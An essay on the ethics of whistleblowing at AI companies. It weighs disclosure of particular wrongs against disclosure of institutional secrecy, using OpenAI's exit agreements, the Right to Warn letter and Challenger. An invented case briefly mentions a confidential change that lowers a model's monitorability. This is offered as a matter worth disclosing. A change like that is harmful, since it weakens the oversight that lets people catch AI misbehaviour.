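# Should insiders disclose specific harms or institutional secrecy?

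## Insiders, confidentiality and the two things a disclosure can reveal

Whistleblowing ordinarily means passing on information about wrongdoing inside one's own organisation in the hope of stopping it. Joseph Darby, a US Army reservist, did this when he told Army criminal investigators about the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. His disclosure concerned specific acts by identifiable people, and the investigators had the power to respond.

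Insiders may also find that their institution routinely withholds information that outsiders need to judge it, even though no single decision breaks a rule. If they have decided to go outside the institution, should they disclose specific harms or the secrecy itself?

A *disclosure of a particular wrong* reveals an identifiable act, omission or danger for which outsiders can hold someone responsible. A *disclosure of institutional secrecy* reveals a standing practice of concealment, whether or not the concealed matter breaks a rule. Textbook definitions tend to focus on particular wrongs. In Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a whistleblower passes on information about what they justifiably believe to be serious moral or legal wrongdoing. The business ethicist Peter Jubb partly combines the two by defining the subject of a disclosure as wrongdoing that someone deliberately keeps from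 others. The philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) goes further in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, where she thinks a leak of state secrets can be justifiable when the state conceals either serious wrongdoing or programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate.

An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or outside evaluator with lawful access to an institution's non-public information. Lawmakers sometimes use a narrower definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether to cover contractors as a central open question, because covering them may improve accountability but may also require developers to set up more reporting channels. A *channel* is a recipient, such as a manager, board, regulator or newspaper, together with a procedure for reporting to that recipient.

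### What binds an insider

Delmas allows that government staff who take an oath of secrecy, or simply accept a post that demands it, usually acquire a *pro tanto* duty of confidentiality, one that has weight but can be outweighed. She denies that a promise binds people regardless of what they promised. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, similarly starts from the observation that people often see whistleblowing in general as at least *pro tanto* wrong, and therefore in need of justification.

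Employees normally sign a confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement (NDA) on their first day. These agreements can be very broad. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders defines confidential information as any non-public information about a company, including internal conversations and safety systems that give it no competitive edge. People who have signed such agreements disagree about how restrictive they are. In a thread started by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said they had signed OpenAI's NDAs at least three times (for a month's work, an event and a talk) and found them perfectly reasonable. Another replied that people who are unsure of the legal boundary end up sharing almost nothing about the organisation.

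Trade-secret law protects a smaller body of information. A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Saunders has in mind knowledge of how an AI company's systems work that would let a rival replicate them. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Charlie Bullock and Arnold (2025) favour strong protection for insiders but accept that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, because under too loose a law a disgruntled employee could hand technical secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. But trade-secret protection can also hinder scrutiny. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists trade secrecy and copyright among the possible obstacles to disclosure about AI, and proposes whistleblowing as one way around them.

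By contrast, a *non-disparagement agreement* bars the signatory from criticising the company, and it can cover even true criticism based entirely on public facts. A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained how the two contracts fit together in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that Adam Scholl co-wrote. Confidentiality already forbids criticism based on what a person saw inside, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, and someone bound by both can say very little against the company.

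AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which *vests* when the employee has earned it. Employees of a private company cannot sell their equity on an exchange, and the METR employee recalled only intermittent chances to sell. A company can therefore put pressure on former employees by threatening to cancel their equity or by leaving them out of the next sale. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would exclude critics from sales.

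The penalties need not be contractual. *Retaliation* is any penalty that an institution imposes because of a disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of equity. A *protected disclosure* is one for which the law forbids retaliation or gives a defence. The METR employee thought informal pressure was one of the main deterrents to speaking out, and that it ranged from less enthusiasm for joint research to making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Motive is hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the discrimination.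 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch present the case as part of a pattern, but the facts they give do not establish why she was dismissed, and they concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

### Leaks, protest resignations and general warnings

Leaking means releasing information without permission, usually to a journalist. A whistleblower may leak, and the government whistleblowers Delmas writes about nearly always do, but people also leak to win an office quarrel or help a competitor. Jubb thought whistleblowers differ because they take a stand, since their disclosure amounts to an indictment. Delmas is less sure that accusation marks the boundary, because a police informer can accuse too, though she agrees that dissent is essential. Saunders describes a case that meets neither standard, in which an employee uses a whistleblower form to submit intellectual property unrelated to any concern,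 hoping that it will get out.

An insider can resign in protest without revealing anything confidential. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," CNBC reported. His position gave this serious accusation weight, but he attached no document or date to that sentence, and readers outside the company could not check it.

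A general warning is even further from whistleblowing, because it does not require inside access. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who would probably have found it harder to sign a disclosure about his own company.

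### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024. He did not mention his exit paperwork, which came out the following month after simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should reward him for what he had probably given up.

Kokotajlo replied that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he accepted when he joined, but had taken on no new ones when he left. That meant giving up equity that he guessed made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 to $2 million. "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he wrote,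 adding that he did not yet know what he would want to say.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the NDA's existence violated it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the passages. Scholl and his co-authors quote one clause requiring the employee to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and another making the employee liable for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach.

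The contract's scope is less certain. Scholl and his co-authors first read it as forbidding anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, replied that the relevant clause was meant only to stop people poaching OpenAI's business relationships, and Scholl and his co-authors added a note admitting that he might be right. The METR employee, who had signed, later took legal advice and came to think that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold agree that courts might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but point out that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

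OpenAI backed down within a week. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported on documents leaked to Vox, which suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former staff it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also released them from non-disparagement unless the obligation was mutual. Kokotajlo had accepted the loss of his equity, but by OpenAI's account the company never took it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also had non-disparagement language in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that July that the company had been removing the language since 1 June and would not enforce it.

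The practice Kokotajlo and Piper revealed closely fits the description of institutional secrecy. Scholl and his co-authors estimated that over 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, and noted that an outsider could easily have mistaken their silence for contentment. The effect continued after the apology. One former employee, whom OpenAI had released from the non-disparagement clause, noticed that they still could not admit the clause had existed, and said nothing publicly until its HR department gave permission.

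The same agreements may also have been a specific wrong. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Whistleblower Network News reported that their lawyers argued the agreements potentially violated an SEC rule and two federal statutes. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and to request the new text. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action.

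### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give a name. The New York Times, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, described the group's charge as "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", which covers both kinds of disclosure.

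The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal that others did not about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, yet had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could share it, they said, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the company. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

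Bullock and Arnold offer a hypothetical that shows the difficulty. A company's own test finds that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, and the company releases it anyway with safeguards that staff think anyone could get round, while misdescribing the results in public. Whether that is illegal, they say, is highly uncertain. An employee who reported it in confidence to a government agency might have no recourse if the company fired them. (Several American bills and statutes since 2024 have tried to close this gap.)

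The letter asks companies to commit to four principles. Saunders attached a class of information to each, which makes them a good deal clearer:

1. **No gag on criticism.** Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements against disparagement over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits. This covers opinions and public facts.
2. **An anonymous process.** Staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, with verifiable anonymity. This covers confidential information related to the concern. Saunders' example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and has reason to keep the matter quiet.
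3. **Open criticism.** Staff could also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Everything else confidential that bears on the concern would be fair to discuss.
4. **A last resort.** Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This covers all confidential information related to a concern, trade secrets included.

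The last of these is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They agreed that no one should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public. Saunders imagines an employee who reports through the process, gets no answer by a thirty-day deadline, and only then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible.

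OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. An internal hotline meets only part of the signatories' request, because they wanted concerns to reach people outside the company's control.

The signatories complained about secrecy in general, but the principles offered as a remedy protect "risk-related" concerns. Saunders defines such a concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. Under that definition, an employee who could show that a company hides things, but not that any system is dangerous as a result, would have an uncertain claim.

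### An invented case

Suppose an engineer works at a company that develops advanced AI models. The engineer signed a confidentiality agreement on joining, holds vested equity, and in the course of ordinary work has learned three things:

- **(a)** The company has published a safety framework, a document setting out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. The framework promises a particular safety test. The company skipped it.
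- **(b)** The company routinely tells outsiders nothing about a certain class of incidents involving its models.
- **(c)** The company has made a confidential design change that reduces a model's *monitorability*, the degree to which people can follow the model's reasoning and detect misbehaviour from it.

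## Disclosure of a particular wrong

Most researchers start from the definition of whistleblowing that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed in 1985, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. An engineer who reported the skipped test in (a) would fit this definition. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) defines whistleblowing in nearly the same words and includes both internal recipients, such as a company hotline or ombudsperson, and outsiders, such as the SEC.

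The definition requires the discloser to be a member of the organization. This excludes burglars and rivals, but it is unclear whether outside evaluators count, since they have inside access but usually work for someone else. The practice must be under the employer's control, so a complaint about a whole industry does not count. It must also be a wrong, although "illegitimate" covers much more than lawbreaking. The recipient must be able to act on the disclosure, which a regulator or a board can do but a friend normally can't. Delmas reports that Jubb used a narrower definition. He required an external recipient and expected the information to enter the public domain, so on his view an employee who reports only to an internal hotline has not blown the whistle.

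The philosopher Sissela Bok identified three elements of whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. A whistleblower openly disagrees with the people in charge, goes against their own side, and holds particular people responsible. Bok thought an accusation must concern a concrete risk, because nobody can assign responsibility for a vague foreboding. Loyalty is the most disputed of the three elements. Oxford University Press notes that some scholars regard whistleblowing as disloyal by definition, while others question this.

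### When an engineer may go public, and when they must

The business ethicist Richard De George wanted a rule of thumb for engineers and other corporate employees who know that a product is unsafe. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording, which comes to this:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has told their superiors about the concern.
3. Having got no satisfaction from them, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.
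4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

An engineer who meets the first three conditions is morally permitted to go public. An engineer who meets all five is obliged to.

De George's extra conditions make more sense as a limit on what morality can demand than as a safeguard against unsupported accusations. An accusation made without documents can do a lot of damage, yet he asks for documents only at the second stage. (The first condition does require that the harm be real, so a sincere but mistaken engineer does not satisfy it.) Given the retaliation that whistleblowers face, Boot asks whether their acts are better described as *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. De George considers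 the sacrifice a duty only when the engineer can expect that people will believe the evidence and that the disclosure will work.

The third condition is demanding because taking a concern up to the board takes time and warns the people who might destroy the evidence. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, has a looser version in which insiders need only use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and to themselves. That seems right, at least when the danger is hours away.

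A deeper disagreement is about whether disclosure should be exceptional. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish an "Extrema Ratio" view, which treats disclosure as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, from a "Deontic" view, which treats it as an ordinary duty that lets an organisation correct itself. They think the two work best together. De George's second and third conditions can accommodate both, because telling a superior about a dangerous product is part of an engineer's job, but telling a newspaper is not.

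### Boisjoly before and after the launch

Roger Boisjoly worked on the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters at Morton Thiokol, which made them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and he and some colleagues feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and let hot gas escape. On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers at two NASA centres challenged the analysis. According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, they argued that the recommendation amounted to new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

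If Boisjoly had telephoned a newspaper that night, De George's conditions would plausibly have permitted it. The threatened harm was serious, and his superiors knew of his concern. He had not gone to Thiokol's board, but under TU Delft's version of the conditions he probably didn't need to, given how little time he had.

They probably did not oblige him to make it. The engineers had data from earlier flights, but experienced people at NASA disputed what the data showed, and an impartial observer hearing both sides at midnight might not have known whom to believe. Boisjoly also lacked strong evidence that a reporter could stop a launch scheduled for the morning. He kept his objections within Thiokol and NASA. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* argues that he could not have done anything effective without violating what he saw as his obligations to his employer.

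Boisjoly did speak publicly afterwards, when he testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. Thiokol treated him as a traitor, Santa Clara University says, and eventually put him on permanent leave. Many people regard his testimony as a model of whistleblowing. The philosopher Michael Davis thought it showed what was wrong with theories like De George's, to which he had three objections.

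De George bases the duty to disclose on a general duty to prevent harm to others, but that general duty usually requires only modest sacrifices. Most people think we should throw a rope to a drowning stranger, but far fewer think we must give up our career to do it. Whistleblowers often do give up their careers, so it is hard to see how the general duty could require them to speak.

Davis also pointed to *missing harm*. Some wrongs that whistleblowers reveal don't threaten to injure anybody. The astronauts were already dead when Boisjoly testified, but he could still prevent a false account of how they had died. Davis accepted that falsifying such an important historical record is a harm in a sense, but not in the sense required by a theory about dangerous products.

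His last objection, *failure*, was that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they warn about, and many of them know this beforehand. If a duty to disclose requires strong evidence that disclosing will prevent the harm, hardly any of them had that duty.

Davis's alternative, as quoted by Oxford University Press, makes the duty "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm." The insider must have learned what they know through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily. They must believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong, and that their work will contribute to it if they keep quiet. Both beliefs must be justified and true. An insider who meets these conditions has a duty to tell the public or someone suited to act on its behalf.

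Boisjoly's testimony fits this much better. His knowledge came from a job he had chosen, and on Davis's account the wrong still in progress was that the commission was being misled. Had he stayed silent, his engineering work would have helped to support a false story. It doesn't matter whether his testimony would save anyone. The burden on him is also easier to justify, because we expect people to give up much more to avoid taking part in a wrong than to stop someone else's.

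Defenders of De George can reply that a false record could have killed more astronauts, because the shuttle was going to fly again and the commission's job was partly to find out how to prevent another disaster. That is a good reply in this case, but it depends on there being more flights. If NASA had already scrapped the shuttle, Boisjoly would still have had a strong reason to correct the record, and Davis can explain that reason more easily than De George can.

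Complicity also fails to explain some duties to disclose. A Thiokol accountant who came across the O-ring data while processing an invoice would have contributed almost nothing to the launch, so Davis's conditions would probably impose no duty to disclose, even if one phone call would save seven people. Accepting both sources of duty seems more sensible. An insider can have a reason to speak because speaking would prevent harm, and a further reason because their own work is part of the wrong.

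### How grave the wrong must be

De George and Davis mostly have companies in mind. Boot's *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (2018) deals with a harder case, in which someone gives state secrets to the public without authorisation. He thinks this is always *pro tanto* wrong because the official breaks a promise, violates the obligations of the role, and takes over a decision about secrecy that belongs to elected politicians and their appointees.

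Boot sets out three conditions that can justify the disclosure anyway. The most important is that it reveal *grave* government wrongdoing. The wrongdoing may be substantive, like corruption, human rights violations or abuse of power. It may also be procedural, which for Boot means that the government secretly carries out policies "of great magnitude" that reasonable people may disagree about, and so prevents public debate about them. He thinks Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) revealed both kinds.

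Boot's other two conditions concern how the whistleblower discloses the wrongdoing. The whistleblower should first try more discreet channels, unless they reasonably believe that doing so would be futile, lead to reprisals or get the evidence destroyed, or unless the danger to people or the environment is imminent. Delmas, whose account has a similar condition, shows why such exceptions matter. She writes that four NSA employees before Snowden used only internal, lawful means, and that the FBI harassed them and the Department of Justice prosecuted one, Thomas Drake. Boot also requires the whistleblower to minimise harm by removing whatever is not strictly needed to demonstrate the wrongdoing and withholding anything that could injure private individuals or national security. He recommends working with a news outlet that knows how to do this.

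If the wrong is not grave enough, the court does not consider the other conditions, however carefully the whistleblower redacted the files. If it is grave enough but the whistleblower neglected one of the procedural conditions, a court could still reduce the sentence. Boot prefers a defence over a *right* to disclose state secrets, because a right would also have to protect people who disclose them wrongly. Under his proposal, disclosure remains a crime, which discourages frivolous or false disclosures, but a defendant who meets all three conditions has a complete defence.

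Boot's first two reasons also apply to private companies, because their staff make promises and occupy roles too. The third does not, at least not directly, because no electorate chose a company's managers to decide what the public may know. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for disclosing corporate secrets than state secrets, although disclosing some corporate secrets, such as how to make a dangerous weapon, could do as much damage as disclosing any state secret.

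### What specificity buys

Boisjoly could describe a specific part, temperature and meeting, so investigators could compare his account with flight records and ask the other people on the call whether it was accurate. Leike's parting statement about OpenAI gave outsiders no comparable details to check, so even if it was accurate, it would not by itself have convinced De George's impartial observer.

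Specific claims are also fairer to the accused. Boot gives fairness to the accused as a reason to try an internal or supervisory body first, which can investigate and take measures against those responsible or explain why no wrongdoing occurred. A manager accused of skipping a test can produce the test report, if there is one. A charge of running a reckless culture is much harder to answer, because nobody has said which facts would refute it.

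Boot's rule about redaction makes sense only once the insider has decided which wrong they are trying to prove. They can then check whether each page in a file is needed to make the case as strong as it is. Someone trying to show that an institution is secretive in general has no obvious place to stop disclosing, since every additional secret is further evidence.

Still, a narrow disclosure can reveal more than the insider intends. Boot recalls Morton Seligman, a US Navy captain who leaked decoded Japanese naval messages to a journalist during the Second World War. The *Chicago Tribune* then reported that the navy had details of Japan's battle plans. It did not say that the Americans had broken the Japanese code, but a careful reader in Tokyo could have worked that out, and Japan would almost certainly have changed the code. Japan never worked it out, so the leak did less harm than it might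 have.

The last benefit is that the recipient usually knows what to do. NASA could have waited for warmer weather to launch. A board that learns of a skipped test can order someone to run it, and a regulator can check a month later whether they have. This is what Near and Miceli's "able to act" amounts to in practice. A board that hears only that staff have lost confidence in the safety culture may want to help but not know where to begin.

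Adding detail to make a claim easier to check often makes its source easier to identify. If only six people knew that the company skipped the test, revealing this narrows the suspects to those six. An insider who needs anonymity may therefore have to leave out the date or document that would persuade people.

### Harm that may never happen

De George wrote about harm that a product "will" do. Boisjoly could not have claimed that Challenger *would* explode, only that launching in the cold was dangerous. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a set of teaching materials on a whistleblowing case at Hughes Aircraft, summarises a 1990 version of the conditions that allows better for such uncertainty. Its first condition is a "substantial threat" of serious harm, and its fifth is a "reasonable chance of success".

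A disclosure can prevent only a harm that would otherwise have happened, so the probability that it prevents one can't be greater than the probability that the harm will happen if everyone keeps quiet. If that probability is 5%, even a disclosure that is certain to remove the danger has a 95% chance of preventing nothing. An insider in this position can't have strong evidence that speaking "will in fact prevent" the harm. They also don't meet TU Delft's version, which requires good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent it.

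But if the harm is a thousand deaths, removing a 5% chance of it saves fifty lives on average. It would be strange if the insider had no duty to speak merely because the disaster was unlikely. The fifth condition should therefore ask whether disclosure is likely to reduce the risk by enough to justify the harm it does. "Reasonable chance of success" can be read this way if success means making people safer, rather than averting a disaster that was certain to happen.

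Davis can avoid some of this arithmetic, because exposing people to a serious risk without telling them may be wrong even if they come to no harm. If so, the insider's work can contribute to a wrong that has already happened. But someone still has to decide which risks are too great to impose, which is more or less what the engineers and managers argued about the night before the launch.

### Shared blame and partial evidence

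No single person caused the Challenger disaster. The engineers advised against launching, NASA's managers pushed back, Thiokol's managers changed their minds, and NASA went ahead. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* recommends studying how workplace organisation and culture help or hinder people who try to fix such problems, which suggests that looking for one culprit would miss a lot.

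De George's conditions require a dangerous product but not a guilty person, so the difficulty of assigning individual blame is little problem for him. An insider can still make a specific disclosure by describing a decision without claiming to know who was most to blame for it, and the company or agency can be answerable for that decision even if no individual made it alone.

It is harder to decide how complicit each person is. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticises another theory for not distinguishing degrees of involvement, and observes that people in a hierarchy have unequal power to counteract unjust practices. The same point applies to Davis. A junior analyst who drew one graph for a misleading presentation has contributed to the wrong, but surely has a weaker duty to expose it than the executive who gave the presentation. The strongest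 duty then falls on those most involved, who may also have the most to lose by speaking.

Insiders often know only part of what happened. An engineer may see that a test is missing from one database without knowing whether another team ran it and stored the results elsewhere. De George's fourth condition would then rule out a duty to go public, and Davis would find no such duty if the engineer's belief turned out to be false. TU Delft's version is slightly less strict because it counts evidence the insider could obtain as well as evidence they already have.

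The less an insider knows about a possible wrong, the stronger the case for going to someone who can find out the rest. Partial evidence may justify a question, such as whether anyone ran a particular test and where the result is, well before it justifies an accusation. A board or regulator with the power to demand records can get the answer. A newspaper usually has no such power, and if it publishes the partial evidence and the missing result then turns up, the insider has accused people wrongly. Boot counts the needless loss of public trust among the harms that untrue or biased disclosures can do.

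### The engineer's three facts

The skipped test in (a) is the easiest of the three to treat as a particular wrong. The omission is identifiable, the company is responsible for it, and the remedy is obvious. The engineer can show the omission with the published promise and the internal record that nobody ran the test, neither of which need reveal how the model works.

It is less clear how serious the wrong is. If the test was meant to detect a dangerous ability and the company released the model without it, the release may pose a substantial threat of serious harm. If the test duplicated another that the model had passed, the company broke its word but probably endangered nobody, and De George's first condition isn't met. Davis could still find a duty to disclose if the broken promise seriously misled people and the engineer had worked on the release. In either case, the engineer should first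 make sure that the test didn't happen, since a colleague may have run it under another name.

With (b), the company's routine silence about a class of incidents, the engineer has no single act to point to. They could disclose one incident that injured someone, and that disclosure would be as checkable as (a). But the company could truthfully answer that it had dealt with that incident, and outsiders would not learn that there were others. Boot's concept of procedural wrongdoing comes closer to describing the whole practice, but he defines it in terms of government policies of great magnitude that the public ought to debate. Showing that a company's unreported incidents belong in the same category would take further argument.

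The confidential design change in (c) is specific, but the harm is only probable, because the change does damage only if the model misbehaves in a way that people would otherwise have caught. The facts given include no promise not to make such a change, so the engineer may be able to identify a danger but not a breach. De George's later wording could permit disclosure if the threat is substantial and the company's managers and board have ignored it. On Davis's view, if the change is seriously wrong, an engineer who built it would also have a stronger reason to speak than one who heard about it over lunch.

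It is also hard to disclose (c) in a way that is both checkable and safe. The engineer could say that monitorability has fallen without revealing the method, which would protect any trade secret but leave the public unable to test the claim. Revealing the method would let other experts test the claim, but it would also let competitors copy the method. An evaluator with access to the model could measure the fall without publishing the method, so for this fact, whom the engineer tells may matter more than how the disclosure is worded.

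## Disclosure of institutional secrecy

The engineer can report fact (b), the company's routine silence about a class of incidents, more easily as a secret than as a particular wrong. To report it as a secret, the engineer has to prove that such incidents happen and that the company routinely hides them, but not that any one incident hurt somebody.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) borrows the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's definition of a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. By this definition, a company that has never thought about publishing its incident reports isn't keeping them secret, though it may start to when a journalist asks for them. For secrecy to be institutional, a rule, contract or habit must also sustain it. A manager who hides one failed test commits a particular wrong that includes the hiding, but the institution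 is secretive if every manager hides failed tests and a new one would soon learn to.

Institutional secrecy can be respectable. Pozen lists four benefits people claim for government secrecy: it keeps information from those who would misuse it, lets officials argue freely and change their minds, protects privacy, and takes fewer resources than deciding case by case what to publish. A company could claim all four. For example, its safety staff may discuss a model's faults more candidly if they know a rival won't read the minutes. An insider who reveals only that a company keeps secrets has therefore not yet revealed anything objectionable.

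### Deep and shallow secrets

Scheppele classified secrets by whether the person they are kept from suspects they exist. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said, the secret is *shallow*. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is *deep*. She can try to uncover the shallow secret, for example by asking a colleague who was there, but she can do nothing about the deep one. Scheppele therefore thought deep secrets were presumptively unjust, and wanted the law to require their disclosure unless there was a compelling reason against it.

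In *Legal secrets*, Scheppele (1988) draws her examples from disputes between private parties. She asks why courts make the seller of a house tell the buyer that the water is off for twelve hours a day, but let a tobacco buyer keep quiet about the imminent end of a blockade that has depressed the price. One explanation is that the secrets differ in depth. Tobacco merchants in a blockaded port know that news could change the price at any moment and can look for it, whereas few house buyers would think to ask whether the water runs all day. *Uncovering the secrets of the common law*, a review of the book, notes an important exception in Scheppele's theory, which is that courts should require disclosure even of a shallow secret when the other party starts at such a disadvantage that they have little chance of discovering it.

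Government secrets are more complicated, because many officials may keep them and many more people may not know about them. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know that the secret exists, who they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it, the secret is very deep. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers adds few people but makes the secret much shallower, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may object. Telling the whole country just after the killing hardly helps, since nobody can then influence the decision.

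The same questions apply to (b). If only one team at the company knows about the incidents, the secret is deep. If the board and an outside evaluator also know, it is shallower, even if no journalist has heard of them.

The depth of a secret also depends on how we describe it. The company could fairly say that everybody knows AI developers keep some things confidential, so its unreported incidents should surprise nobody. Pozen calls this the problem of specification and admits that he has no general solution, but he thinks it matters whether what people already knew gave them real notice. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was keeping military secrets, but that did not prepare them to learn that it had run radiation experiments on human subjects. For (b), we can ask whether someone who had read everything the company published would have guessed that this class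 of incidents existed.

The depth of a secret measures how helpless outsiders are, and so how much difference an insider could make by telling them that the secret exists. It does not measure how harmful the secret is: a surprise party is a deep but harmless secret, and Jenny-Brooke Condon warns in the *Washington University Law Review* of shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct.

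### Secret rules about secrets

Citizens may accept a secret they know nothing about if they know and accept the rule for keeping it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson therefore argued that officials in a democracy may keep a *first-order* secret, such as the name of an undercover agent, as long as there is *second-order publicity*, meaning that the public can learn of and debate the decision to keep secrets of that kind. The American rules for classifying documents partly meet this test because the government publishes them in an executive order. A secret policy of secrecy fails it because people cannot object to a rule they have never heard of.

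Kant proposed a similar test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim*, the principle behind it, could not survive publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the test applies only to the maxim and not to the action, which may leave room for actual secrecy. For example, a police force can announce that it uses undercover officers without naming them. But Kant's test is hypothetical, while Thompson wanted the rule to actually be public. A company could pass Kant's test with a rule it would be willing to publish, but fail Thompson's if it never published the rule.

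OpenAI's exit agreement failed Thompson's test because signatories could not even acknowledge it, so outsiders did not know about it. The public knows that technology companies make their staff sign ordinary confidentiality agreements, even though it doesn't know the facts those agreements protect. Readers of Kelsey Piper's report learned how to interpret former employees' silence, but nothing about OpenAI's models.

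An insider may be able to reveal a rule of this kind without revealing anything it protects. Pozen argues that there are many ways to make state secrets shallower without publishing their contents. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that people who use the US Freedom of Information Act find it hard to request information they don't know exists, so even making a secret shallower would help them. With (b), the engineer could describe the category of incident that the company never reports, without describing any particular incident. That would be a much smaller breach of confidence than handing over the incident files. Someone who wants to expose a secretive institution can also sensibly stop once outsiders know enough to ask for the information.

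This won't work when the secret's existence is itself sensitive, as it was when the US Navy had broken the Japanese code. The engineer's fact (c) may be a milder example. Merely saying that the company has found a useful design that makes its model harder to monitor could prompt competitors to look for it.

### What secrecy does to the people who keep it

Secrecy can also impair the judgment of the insiders who keep it. In *Secrets* (1983), Bok argued that it does so by shutting out criticism and leaving them with stale, untested beliefs. Pozen reports a similar argument from critics of government secrecy, that even perfectly virtuous officials who decide things in secret may overlook important facts and amplify their existing biases. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people argue more freely in private. Presumably both effects are real, and which is larger depends on whether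 anyone in the group disagrees.

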